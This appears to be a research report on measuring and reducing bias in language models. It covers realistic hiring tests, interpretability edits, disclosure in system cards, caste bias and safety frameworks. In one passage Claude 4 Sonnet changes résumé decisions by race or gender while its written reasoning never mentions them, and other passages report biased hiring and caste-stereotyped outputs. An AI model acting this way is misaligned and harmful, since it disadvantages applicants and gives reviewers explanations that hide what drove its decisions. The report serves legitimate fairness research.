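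Some extrinsic tests have the same weakness. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, point out that few users would ask a chatbot to guess whether an unknown girl or boy is better at maths, as some bias benchmarks do. They compared three of these "trick tests" with three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, describing imaginary users of a product and writing exercises for people learning English. All six measured how seven models linked gender with occupation. The model that looked least biased in the trick tests was no more likely than a randomly chosen model to be the least biased in the realistic tasks. Results on the realistic tasks also correlated little with one another, so a company that tested bedtime stories would learn little about the other two. With only seven models, the study could have missed a weak relationship, but a company choosing a model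 would need a strong one.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight newer models with Chilean surnames that suggest social class and found a similar mismatch. In the association test, each model divided 100 points among schools or universities of different status for a person with a given surname. Seven models gave high-status institutions significantly more points for elite surnames than for common ones, and for Gemini 3.6 Flash the difference was 62 points. The models then scored invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, with only the surname changed. For Gemini and four other models, the effect of an elite surname was smaller than 0.1 standard deviations, the limit Abdullah X had set in advance for a negligible difference. The other three results were too imprecise or too close to the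 limit to classify.

Across the eight models, the correlation between the association and the decisions was only 0.20. This is weak evidence because, with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Hardly any model favoured elite surnames, so there was also little bias for an association score to predict. Gemini's result is more informative because a very strong association had almost no effect on its decisions. Here, a company relying on the association test would have spent money on a bias that did little harm. The opposite error, where a model does well on a stereotype test but rates AAE speakers as less hireable, is more dangerous for marginalised groups.

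### Evidence that internal bias does carry over

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, suspected that earlier studies had found weak links between a model's bias and its bias on a task because they measured the two differently. They used the same measure for both, comparing how often a model decides that a pronoun refers to, say, the physician in a sentence when the pronoun is "he" and when it is "she". Across 40 occupations, the bias in four models' basic predictions correlated at 0.94 or higher with the bias in their answers to a prompt.

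However, both measurements used the same sentences, which come from one of the tests that Lum and colleagues call trick tests. The result shows that a stereotype persists when a researcher asks the same question in another format, but not that it would appear in a bedtime story or a hiring decision. The correlation can also be high even when the amount of bias changes a lot. Prompting reduced the average bias of Llama 3 70B from 22% to 10%, although the model still linked broadly the same occupations with men and with women.

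A more direct test is to reduce the internal bias and see whether decisions become fairer. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, did this for gender. They asked models questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan, with "women" and "men" as the possible answers, and measured

gap = |P(stereotyped answer) − P(other answer)|

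where the two probabilities add up to 1. A model that gives "women" 75% and "men" 25% has a gap of 0.5. Their training makes the stereotyped answer less likely and the other answer more likely, but it also penalises any difference between the two. Without that penalty, the model could swing too far and start to blame men. A further penalty keeps its answers to neutral prompts close to the original ones.

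Arzaghi and colleagues then tested three retrained models on decisions about credit, employment and income, using standard datasets. Their method adapts "concept unlearning", which researchers developed to remove unsafe or private material from a model. Fairness between men and women improved in most settings, without a significant loss of accuracy. So reducing internal bias sometimes helps, even though an intrinsic score can be a poor way to choose between models. The experiment covered only men and women, and benchmark datasets are much tidier than a bank's or an employer's records.

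### Anti-bias instructions in a realistic hiring task

A company that can't retrain a model can still instruct it not to discriminate. Earlier studies found that such instructions worked well, but *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that they often fail when the prompt more closely resembles one a real employer would use.

In one study, researchers had models read résumés and decide whether to invite each applicant to an interview. The résumés had the same qualifications but different signals of race or gender, such as the name. Each prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a brief reminder of discrimination law to a detailed account of fair hiring. With a simple prompt, interview rates differed little between groups, with gaps close to zero.

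Karvonen and Marks then added the employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points, even with the anti-bias instructions still in place. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap between Black and white applicants grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they received details about Meta and had to answer yes or no. Asking these models to reason before answering removed the gap, but adding the top-10% rule brought it back.

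Every gap favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, so the experiment isn't evidence that these models keep Black people out of jobs. Meta's statements about diversity don't seem to explain the gaps, which stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks removed the statements. The experiment does show that an employer can test an instruction, find no bias, and then lose the instruction's protection by adding ordinary details to the prompt. The direction of the bias may also depend on whether a name or a dialect signals race, since Törnberg's 19 models slightly favoured people with Black names but rated speakers of African American English as less hireable.

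Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the applicant's race or gender changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. An employer whose staff checked these explanations would not have detected the bias from them.

### Changing the signals inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop the model from using race and gender, instead of asking it not to. Their repair has four steps:

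1. Run a set of invented texts about people of each race and gender through the model, and average its internal signals for each group.
2. Use the difference between two groups' averages to find a direction in the signals that corresponds to race or gender.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. Move every signal to that midpoint while the model reads a real résumé.

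For one direction, the last step is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v is the original signal, u is the direction, v·u is the signal's position along it and b is the midpoint. If the signals average 4 along the race direction for white applicants and 2 for Black applicants, the edit sets everyone to 3. Information that lies in other directions, such as an applicant's experience, stays the same.

The edit reduced the gaps in four openly available models to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to less than one. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college such as Howard University. Hiding names would not have removed that clue. The side effects were mostly small. On a broad test of knowledge, two models lost half a point or less, while two versions of Gemma 3 lost 1.1 and 3.7 points.

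The method comes from interpretability, a core area of safety research, and Karvonen had a grant from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of that research. In this case, safety research and its funders supported a fairness fix instead of crowding it out. The fix's immediate effect was to remove an advantage for Black and female applicants. It might also remove a disadvantage, but Karvonen and Marks found no such case to test.

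Their hiring task was still simpler than a real one. It usually lacked a detailed job description, and it compared only Black with white applicants and women with men. They did not test whether the edit would protect someone whose race the model inferred from dialect.

### Who can use a method, and for which bias

Karvonen and Marks could not apply their edit to GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini because it requires access to a model's internal signals. A company that only rents a model cannot use the unlearning method either, because that method changes the model's weights. Such a company can rewrite its prompts or adjust the model's answers afterwards. Sivakumar and colleagues also tested several anti-bias prompts, and none worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

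This obstacle is only partly technical. Customers lack the access to repair a closed model themselves, but its developer has all the access it needs and could offer the edit as a setting for customers who use the model in hiring. Whether the developer does so depends more on its incentives.

Most methods are also limited because they target a single association. An early method removed the gender direction from the numerical representations of words, so that "computer programmer" would no longer be closer to "he" than to "she". Later research found that such methods "are mostly hiding the bias rather than removing it", according to *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024). Words with similar gender stereotypes stayed close to one another, so a program could still group them together.

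Removing an association everywhere can also make a model less useful. A model that ignores gender may suit a lender but not a doctor who needs it to take pregnancy into account. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that helps find clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning or living in a home. Training a model to avoid racist language might leave it unable to do this. An edit that works while the model is running has an advantage here, because a company could apply it only to hiring.

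### Why fair parts can make an unfair whole

Products often combine several models, and testing each one separately is not enough. Anthis and colleagues summarise the problem as "fairness does not compose", and credit Dwork and Ilvento (2019) with the clearest statement of it. Under a common rule of thumb for hiring, one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. Suppose an employer uses one model to filter résumés and another to score video interviews, and 1,000 equally qualified people apply from each of two groups.

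| | Group A | Group B | Group B's rate as a share of group A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the résumé filter | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 680 of 1,000 (68%) | 85% |
| Pass the interview after the filter | 400 of 800 (50%) | 289 of 680 (42.5%) | 85% |
| Pass both steps | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 289 of 1,000 (28.9%) | 72% |

Each step passes the 80% test with a ratio of 85%, but together they fail it because the ratios multiply to about 72%. To keep the combined ratio at 80%, two steps with equal ratios would each need about 89.4%, and three would each need about 92.8%. Testing steps separately can also overstate the final gap, because a later step may reverse the gap left by a first step with a ratio of 80%, though this doesn't help an applicant wrongly rejected at the start. The employer has to measure the final outcome for everyone who applied, which neither supplier can do alone.

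Raman and colleagues warn that when many organisations build on the same model, one person can meet the same error repeatedly. If five employers each reject half of their applicants independently, about 3% of people who apply to all five will get no interview. If all five use the same model in the same way, that figure could be 50%. Each employer's selection rate is the same in both cases, so nobody would notice the difference by checking one company at a time.

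### Whether a general-purpose model can be fair

Anthis and colleagues argue that no developer could make one general-purpose language model fair in all its uses, even with much better tests. Part of their argument concerns an approach to fairness that withholds information such as gender from a program. A language model learns from text full of such information and can often infer it from someone's writing. Deleting that information would damage the text. If a story says that Alice grew up in Portugal and so found a trip to South America easy, removing "Portugal" would leave it unclear why the trip was easy.

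Another main argument from principle is that different uses have different fairness requirements. Lechner and colleagues (2021) proved that no useful model can be fair for every population it might serve. A general-purpose model has no fixed population, and one task may require information that another should ignore. Even a fair model could also become part of an unfair product.

Several of the points Anthis and colleagues make concern current practice and could change. Developers publish too little about their training data and how people use their models. Testing every combination of population, task and characteristic would be too much work to do by hand. They also say that existing techniques can't correct a bias for one task without damaging something else.

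The hiring experiment weakens the last point. The edit corrected two biases in one task, usually with little downside, and an employer could switch it off for other work. The experiment doesn't refute the arguments from principle, because someone still has to decide which characteristics a model should ignore in each use. But those arguments matter less for real products than the word "impossibility" suggests, because an employer needs a hiring tool that is fair to its own applicants, not a model that is fair to everyone in every task. Anthis and colleagues accept that testing a model for a specific use is still worthwhile. They also say that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that a new definition of fairness might avoid the problem.

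Raman and colleagues offer an answer to the impossibility argument, though they don't discuss it directly. They agree that nobody can set one fair outcome for a model with unknown uses, so they propose rules about process instead. Under these rules, companies that supply models would study how their training choices affect fairness and disclose which businesses use their models. Businesses that build products would disclose what they use the model for and how they personalise its answers, then test the product in that setting. For example, an employer could run a hiring tool on past applications before launch and keep checking its decisions afterwards.

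This proposal fits the hiring results well. A test that included the employer's own text would have found the bias before anyone lost an interview, while one without it would have missed most of the bias. However, testing does not fix the bias, and Raman and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure does not guarantee accountability. Testing also requires information about users' identities, which could expose non-citizens or queer people to surveillance. They recommend collecting as little of this information as possible and restricting who can see it.

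### Tests that combine race with gender or class

Fairness is especially hard to test in context for people who belong to more than one marginalised group, partly because the usual measures become less reliable. Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave six models BBQ questions that combined race with gender or with social class. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer versions have since replaced.

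When a question lacked the information needed to answer it, five of the models usually said so. They did this almost every time for questions about race and gender, but only 82–91% of the time for questions about race and class. Llama 3 did so just 24% and 46% of the time, respectively. Because the five models so rarely named a person, other fairness measures were almost useless. One of them divides the rate of favourable answers for one group by the rate for another, so it has no upper limit when the second group receives none, which happened often. Such a test is a poor guide to hiring, where the model has to choose someone.

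When the question did contain the answer, all six models were less accurate on race and class if the answer contradicted a stereotype. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, got 67% of those questions right, compared with 80% when the answer matched a stereotype. Boufaied and colleagues report the reverse for race and gender in five models. That finding is doubtful because, for all six models, their accuracy figures for answers that contradict a stereotype are identical to their figures for a separate bias measure, possibly because of a copying error. The result for race and class doesn't depend on those figures, and it suggests that a test of race alone could miss errors about, for example, a Latino taxi driver.

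The models were also asked a sample of questions 20 times each. In 112 of these, the question implied something bad, such as who was trying to buy drugs, but lacked the information needed to answer it. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a stereotyped answer at least once to 12 of the 112, Llama 3 to all of them, and Claude Sonnet 4 to none. A company that asked each question only once could therefore miss some of the biased answers that its customers would eventually see.

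### What debiasing toolkits can fix

Some researchers have tried to make debiasing easier by collecting methods in free software packages. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) presents a package with 13 bias datasets, a range of measures and debiasing methods that work with a popular library for language models. An engineer no longer has to find the code for each method and rewrite it for a new model.

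Pérez-Peralta and colleagues' own demonstration shows why convenience isn't enough. They applied eight debiasing methods to BERT, an older language model, while training it for nine language tasks. They measured bias with a single intrinsic test, which checked whether the model linked men with maths and women with the arts. A positive score means it did, and a negative score means the reverse. One method, which discourages the model from concentrating on a few words, lowered the average score from 0.244 to 0.049, and they call it a very appealing option.

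That average fell because scores in opposite directions cancelled out. On one task the method produced a score of −0.762, a strong association of women with maths. The average size of the bias scores, ignoring direction, was 0.244 before debiasing and 0.247 after. Another method, which retrains only part of the model, reduced the average size to 0.086. But seven of the eight methods increased the score on a task about film reviews. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and say that firmer conclusions would require repeated runs. They did not test whether any method made a decision fairer.

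*FairLMs* (Zhang, Larionov and colleagues, 2026) addresses more of the practical obstacles. Its software package offers 33 bias measures, 14 debiasing components and 14 checks on the quality of datasets and scoring tools. Before running a method, the package checks whether the user has the access the method requires, so an engineer with a rented model finds out immediately if it needs the model's weights. This supplies some of the information that Ghosh and Wilson wanted researchers to put in a fact sheet. The package also supports some rented models and repeats the measurements after debiasing.

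Checking a dataset saves time, but it doesn't give a customer access to a closed model. Some debiasing methods need only the model's scores, the correct outcomes and each person's group. A company could therefore use one of these, which sets a different pass mark for each group, with a rented model, but many companies don't record their applicants' race or disability. Repeating a measurement is useful only if the measurement predicts what happens in the product. Dataset checks may expose a badly designed test, but an employer can't use them to find out how its résumé filter and interview scorer will work together.

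Neither team reports a test in a deployed product. The packages make a method easier to try, which may matter most to a small company with few engineers. That company would still have to build a test from its own prompts and follow applicants through every stage of selection to find out whether the method helps them.

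## What companies test and disclose about bias before release

Free software makes bias testing cheaper, but a company still has to want the results. One view is that fairness findings rarely reach products mainly because companies gain little from finding and fixing bias.

The people whom a biased product harms are often not the people who pay for it. An employer buys the software that ranks applicants, and an applicant whom it wrongly rejects rarely finds out why, so she can't complain to the supplier or switch to a competitor. Suppose the supplier would have to spend $200,000 to test the software and fix what it finds. If outsiders have a 2% chance of exposing a bias, and exposure would cost $5 million in lost sales, the supplier's expected loss from doing nothing is

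0.02 × $5 million = $100,000

Doing nothing is therefore cheaper than testing. If the chance of exposure were 10%, the expected loss would be $500,000 and testing would pay for itself. Neither calculation includes the applicants' losses.

Publishing the result also puts a company at a disadvantage to competitors that never ran the test, because it gives journalists a story about bias in the company's model.

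If this view is right, companies are likely to test for bias only while it helps their business, even if they know how to test. If the main obstacle is technical, as the failures of debiasing methods outside the laboratory suggest, companies that have learned to test a model are likely to keep doing it.

### What developers publish

The largest study of what developers disclose is *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* by Reuel, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues (2025). (Another Ghosh reviewed debiasing research with Wilson.) They collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from outside evaluators. They looked for seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data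 or moderate content.

For each subject, they scored the amount of detail from 0 to 3:

- 0 if the source had nothing on the subject
- 1 for a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias
- 2 for a concrete result, such as a benchmark score, with little explanation of the method
- 3 for enough detail to understand the test and put the result in context

They adapted the scale for environmental impact and financial costs, where a developer might report its hardware or energy use instead of a test. The table averages their quarterly scores for the developers' reports by year and leaves out three reports from before 2021.

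| Year | Reports | Bias and stereotypes | Sensitive content | Unequal performance | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7 | 1.29 | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.43 |
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

Between 2022 and 2025, the score for bias fell by about 40% and the score for sensitive content by less than 30%. Part of the fall could be due to a change in which developers were releasing models, since many more published reports in the later years. Reuel and colleagues therefore also compared each developer's releases with its earlier ones. Meta reported on bias in detail for three of its early models, including Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent one. The researchers saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

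The trend may not have continued. In the third quarter of 2025 the bias score rose to 1.09, its highest since early 2023, but only 11 reports came out that quarter.

Averages for individual developers vary widely:

| Developer | Bias and stereotypes | Sensitive content | Unequal performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Cohere | 1.83 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
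| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Z.ai | 0.29 | 1.43 | 0.00 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.45 | 1.36 |

Google reported more about bias than Anthropic did, and OpenAI gave more detail on bias than on sensitive content. The overall gap between reporting on bias and reporting on sensitive content comes mostly from other developers, such as the Chinese company Z.ai. These comparisons use averages across each developer's models over several years, so a company with a good average may have published little about its latest model.

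Outside evaluators gave far more detail. Reuel and colleagues gave them an average score of 2.64, against 0.77 for developers, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because a developer's report scores zero for every subject it omits. The outside average can't include such zeros. Few studies of bias also measure carbon emissions, for example, so counting every omitted subject as zero would bring the average far below 2.64. Developers may still do worse on a fair comparison, since most of their bias scores are below 2, even at the companies that report the most.

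The scores also measure only what developers reported. A developer can earn a 3 by describing a poor test thoroughly, and gets a 0 if it keeps its tests private, however good they are.

### What developers said about their priorities

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits in September 2025 to find out why developers report so little. One person at a company said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same person said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

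Several interviewees contrasted bias with toxic or otherwise sensitive content. Businesses that buy models worry about embarrassing answers, so their risk management already covers toxicity. A screenshot of a chatbot using a slur can damage a brand within hours. If a model rates speakers of African American English as slightly less hireable, no single screenshot can show it, because the bias appears only when someone compares many answers.

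Other answers fit the technical explanation better. One interviewee said that bias depends heavily on context and that "there are no evals for them". Dozens of bias datasets do exist, but the complaint is fair because a general test predicts little about bias in a particular product. Others said that new tests take a long time to design and that they had too few researchers to do it.

Disclosures about environmental impact help separate the two explanations. Developers can usually estimate how much electricity they used to train a model, and many did so in 2022, when the average score was 1.71. By 2025 it had fallen to 0.23. Measuring electricity didn't get harder in those three years, though some data centre operators withhold information that developers need. One interviewee gave a simpler reason, that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and companies didn't want to look bad.

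Meta's record on bias follows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The company published detailed results for Llama 2, so it knew how to produce them. It may have lost confidence in the tests, but the interviews suggest that changing incentives at least partly explain the shift.

Companies sometimes publish bias tests when the subject matters to their customers. OpenAI tested GPT-5 for political bias with 500 prompts and said that bias undermines trust, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*. Political bias affects how a large part of the public sees ChatGPT, but it is a separate problem from bias against marginalised groups. A model that treats conservatives and liberals alike can still rank disabled applicants lower.

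### Settling for a test that is good enough

The people who want to test for bias inside a company seldom decide what the company does. In *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Madaio and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 fairness experts from industry and universities. They found that these experts have to balance fairness against other interests, often lack the power or the access to data that a good test requires, and have to persuade colleagues that the work is worth doing.

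These constraints lead to what Smith and colleagues call satisficing, or accepting a satisfactory result when the ideal one is out of reach. They study recommender systems, which choose the songs, videos or products to show someone. A team might want to know whether such a system neglects musicians from minority ethnic groups, but the company doesn't record ethnicity and the managers won't pay to collect it. The team could settle for comparing men with women, using data it already has.

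Testing only for gender bias is a sensible compromise for a team, since a partial test is better than none and may win support for a fuller one later. But if many teams make the same compromise, they will all miss the same groups. Researchers concentrate on gender for a similar reason, so academic work won't necessarily fill the gap.

People in ordinary software jobs describe pressures similar to those that fairness experts may blame on their managers. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) reports on interviews with 26 practitioners in several countries, who often gave fairness a lower priority than missing features, delivery deadlines or the model's effectiveness. Many also had trouble defining fairness, so better incentives alone wouldn't tell them what to measure, and they were inconsistent about documenting and checking it.

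*Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018) used interviews with 35 practitioners on 25 product teams at ten large companies, and a survey of 267 more, to find out what support they needed. It found several mismatches between the problems these teams faced and the solutions researchers were proposing.

### Changing only the user's name

At least one large company has made a bias test part of its release process. In October 2024, OpenAI researchers published a study of whether a chatbot treats its own users equally, which they called first-person fairness. Most fairness research concerns third-person cases, such as an employer using a model to judge applicants. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) summarises the study.

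The test relies on names because users often give them, for example when they ask for help with an email, and ChatGPT can remember a name from one conversation to the next. It has three main steps:

1. Take a request, such as "Write a story", and have ChatGPT answer it for users with different names, for instance John and Amanda.
2. Show the answers to a second language model, without the names, and have it judge whether the difference between them reflects a harmful stereotype.
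3. Repeat this for a very large number of requests and see how often such differences occur.

Because only the name changes, a consistent difference between the answers must come from the name. One pair of answers can't show this, since a chatbot rarely writes the same story twice, even for the same person. But if Amanda's stories were about nurses and John's about surgeons in request after request, chance would no longer plausibly explain the difference.

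Using a model as the judge also let OpenAI analyse real conversations without its researchers reading them. To check the model's ratings, the researchers had people rate a set of publicly available chats. The model's ratings on gender matched the human ratings more than 90% of the time.

In OpenAI's tests, answers were equally accurate whatever gender or race the user's name suggested. Harmful stereotypes appeared in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% for some types of task with older models. They were most common in responses to requests for stories. OpenAI's separate figure of less than 1% is the share of name-based differences in answers that were harmful. Many of the differences were harmless or a matter of taste, such as giving women more stories with female heroes.

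A rate of 0.1% is low for any one user, but it would mean 100,000 stereotyped answers in every 100 million. The rate is also an average across all requests, and most requests, such as a question about the boiling point of water, are unlikely to prompt a stereotype. It could be much higher for someone who mainly wants career advice.

The results for race are less reliable than those for gender because the judge's ratings matched the human raters' less often. The judge found fewer harmful stereotypes about race than about gender, which may mean that ChatGPT used fewer of them or that the judge missed more.

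OpenAI acknowledged that the study mainly covered conversations in English, common American names, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. The study could not detect the dialect bias that Hofmann and colleagues found, because it never varied the wording of the request. It also was not meant to detect discrimination against job applicants by employers who use the model, because the applicants are not the model's users.

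### What happened to the test in 2026

In 2024 OpenAI promised to make the first-person fairness test part of its standard evaluations and to use it to inform deployment decisions. It kept the first part of that promise for at least one model. The bias section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published in July 2026, consists entirely of a version of the test.

This version is narrower than the original study. It uses more than 600 difficult prompts and compares only male with female names, leaving out race. OpenAI may have dropped race because the judge was less reliable on it, but it gives no reason in the card. The judge is still GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

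The prompts are about ten times as likely as ordinary ones to produce a biased answer, so OpenAI converts the result into an estimate for normal use:

estimated bias = difference measured on the difficult prompts / 10

Dividing by ten would turn a difference of 2% on the test into an estimate of 0.2%. This conversion is rough and may underestimate bias in newer models, because OpenAI chose prompts that had produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o mini, an older model. A newer model might do well on these prompts but poorly on others that OpenAI didn't select.

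OpenAI presents the results in a chart but doesn't say whether they are better or worse than before. The text refers readers to the wrong chart, one about factual errors. OpenAI sets no score in the section on bias that would delay a release, so it is hard to see how the test informs deployment decisions, which was the second part of the promise.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two months later, doesn't report the test. It has no section on bias, and its reference list omits the first-person fairness study. The seven safety points that open the card don't mention bias, and neither do the evaluations OpenAI added later that month for two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI did test how Astra responds to hateful requests that combine text and images, but that test doesn't measure whether the model treats users equally.

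OpenAI may still have run the test and left out an unremarkable result, and it could report the test again for other models. But outsiders can't check an unpublished result or tell whether Astra is more or less biased than GPT-5.6.

OpenAI's coverage had already narrowed by July. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published scores for GPT-5 and Claude 4 on BBQ, the stereotype benchmark that includes the question about the slim and the obese patient. BBQ covers nine characteristics, including disability, religion and sexual orientation. The bias section for GPT-5.6 doesn't include it. BBQ was a weak test, and leading models had been close to the top score for some time, so OpenAI lost little information about them by dropping it. However, the more realistic test that replaced it covers only one characteristic.

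### Caste, which the usual tests miss

BBQ has no questions about caste, and the first-person fairness test uses American names, so a model could pass both and still discriminate against Dalits. In October 2025, MIT Technology Review reported evidence of caste bias in OpenAI's models, in *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias*. In one case from the article, the sociologist Dhiraj Singha asked ChatGPT to improve the English in a fellowship application, and it also changed his surname to Sharma, which is associated with privileged castes.

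The magazine had GPT-5 complete 105 sentences with either "Dalit" or "Brahmin". GPT-5 gave the stereotyped answer in 80 of them. For example, it labelled the clever man a Brahmin and the sewage cleaner a Dalit. The magazine also tested Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which depicted "a Dalit job" as a dark-skinned man with a broom or in a manhole.

The 76% rate comes from forcing a model to choose between two groups, the kind of trick test that Lum and colleagues criticised, so it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT insults or disadvantages Dalit users. Singha's experience is closer to ordinary use but is only one case. Together, the test result and Singha's case are good reason to run a more realistic test. OpenAI could adapt its own method by replacing the American names with Indian surnames that suggest different castes.

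OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's questions about the findings, and referred it to published information about Sora's training and evaluation. India is OpenAI's second-largest market, so the company has a commercial reason to avoid offending users there, but evidently a large market doesn't guarantee that a company tests for the biases that matter in it. The users whom caste bias could harm most are also likely to be less wealthy and so bring in less revenue.

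### When public audits changed products

Companies responded very differently to an earlier audit, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. *Gender Shades* tested how well commercial software could identify a person's gender from a photograph. It named the three suppliers, Microsoft, IBM and Face++, and showed that all three companies' software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

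In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on new versions that all three companies had released and added two suppliers, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows how often each product misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women.

| Supplier | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
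| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

The three companies named in the first audit improved a great deal in little more than a year. Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, did much worse than two of those three, though Kairos was not much worse than the third, IBM. This is some of the best evidence that outside pressure can get fairness findings into products.

It has weaknesses as an experiment. The first audit didn't test Amazon or Kairos, so they may have improved too, from an even worse start. The second audit reused the first audit's photographs of members of parliament, so the companies could have tuned their software for pictures like these, although a change that large probably helped on other photographs too. A program that identifies gender more accurately still sorts everyone into two genders, which doesn't help non-binary people.

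The audit was hard to ignore because it gave each company a simple number that a journalist could print beside a competitor's. Anyone could also repeat the test, so a company that did nothing was more likely to be caught again. The companies could also fix much of the problem with well-understood methods, such as training on more varied faces.

Audits of language models seldom have all of these features. Outside evaluators publish many detailed studies of bias, but they use dozens of benchmarks that measure different things, and a developer can fairly argue that none of them resembles its product. The number of studies therefore matters less than whether companies and their customers take the results of a few seriously. Testing the same products regularly and naming the suppliers would be closer to what worked for face analysis.

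### Whether safety findings travel faster

Preference training and guardrails became standard in chatbots within a few years, while most debiasing methods never reached products, possibly because the companies that build models also do much of the safety research. A researcher at such a company has access to the model, knows which methods are practical, and can talk to the engineers who decide what goes into the next release. A fairness researcher at a university usually has none of these advantages.

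The history of first-person fairness supports this explanation. It is fairness research, but it reached a system card, and its inventors worked at OpenAI. Whether a method reaches a system card may therefore depend more on who produced it than on its field.

Developing a fix inside a company does not guarantee that it reaches a product, though. Sturman and colleagues built their repair for toxicity filters at Google, but they did not report that any product used it. Demand also matters. Reuel and colleagues' interviewees said that customers worry about toxic answers. People inside the company therefore want a method that prevents such answers even before anyone publishes one.

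No study seems to have measured whether safety findings reach products faster than fairness findings. A researcher could list methods from both fields published in the same year and record how long each took to appear in a system card or product announcement. Comparing company researchers' methods with outsiders' methods within each field would then show whether any difference comes from the field or from who employs the researchers.

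The results could mislead because companies may publish a method only after deciding to use it, which would make their own research seem to reach products very quickly. System cards are better evidence of tests than of repairs, because a developer that changes its training data to reduce a bias may never mention it. The Astra card raises another problem, since a company can stop reporting a test but continue to run it.

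## What safety frameworks and laws require about discrimination

OpenAI can leave a bias test out of a system card because it publishes such tests by choice. For some other dangers, large developers have promised in their frontier safety frameworks what they will test for and how they will respond to the results. Some laws now refer to these frameworks, so it matters whether they cover discrimination.

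### How a frontier safety framework works

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. By March 2025, twelve developers had published such a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A key part of these policies is what Bengio and colleagues call "if-then commitments", which usually have three elements:

1. a capability threshold, such as being able to give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon
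2. a test that shows whether a new model has reached the threshold
3. safeguards that the developer must then apply, such as tighter security, limits on use and real-time monitoring

In 2025 several developers could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, so they added safeguards as a precaution. Some commitments are stricter, such as OpenAI's framework, which says that if a model could create unprecedented ways to cause severe harm, the company must halt further development until its safeguards meet a set standard.

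Developers wrote their safety frameworks voluntarily, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new legislation increasingly uses them to hold companies to account. California, for example, requires companies to be transparent about their frameworks. If a framework leaves out a danger, a law that relies on it may not cover that danger either.

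Ten of the 12 safety frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compare do not list discrimination. A company can therefore follow its framework even if its model disadvantages Black people in housing, jobs or criminal justice, as Silva and Oduro complain.

One likely reason for omitting discrimination is that the thresholds measure what a model can do. A model may become able to help make a weapon only when it is advanced enough, so a developer can watch for that point. Discrimination has no such starting point, since even GPT-2 linked African American English with laziness. Discrimination also depends on how a customer uses the model, which the developer may not know before release.

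A developer could still write an if-then commitment about discrimination, triggered by a measured gap between groups instead of a capability. For example, if interview rates for equally qualified groups differ by more than five percentage points in a realistic hiring test, the developer must correct the model and retest it before selling it for hiring. Somebody would have to choose the threshold and the test. But Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks seldom set explicit numerical risk thresholds even for the dangers they cover, so the lack of an agreed number is a poor reason to leave out discrimination.

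### The two exceptions

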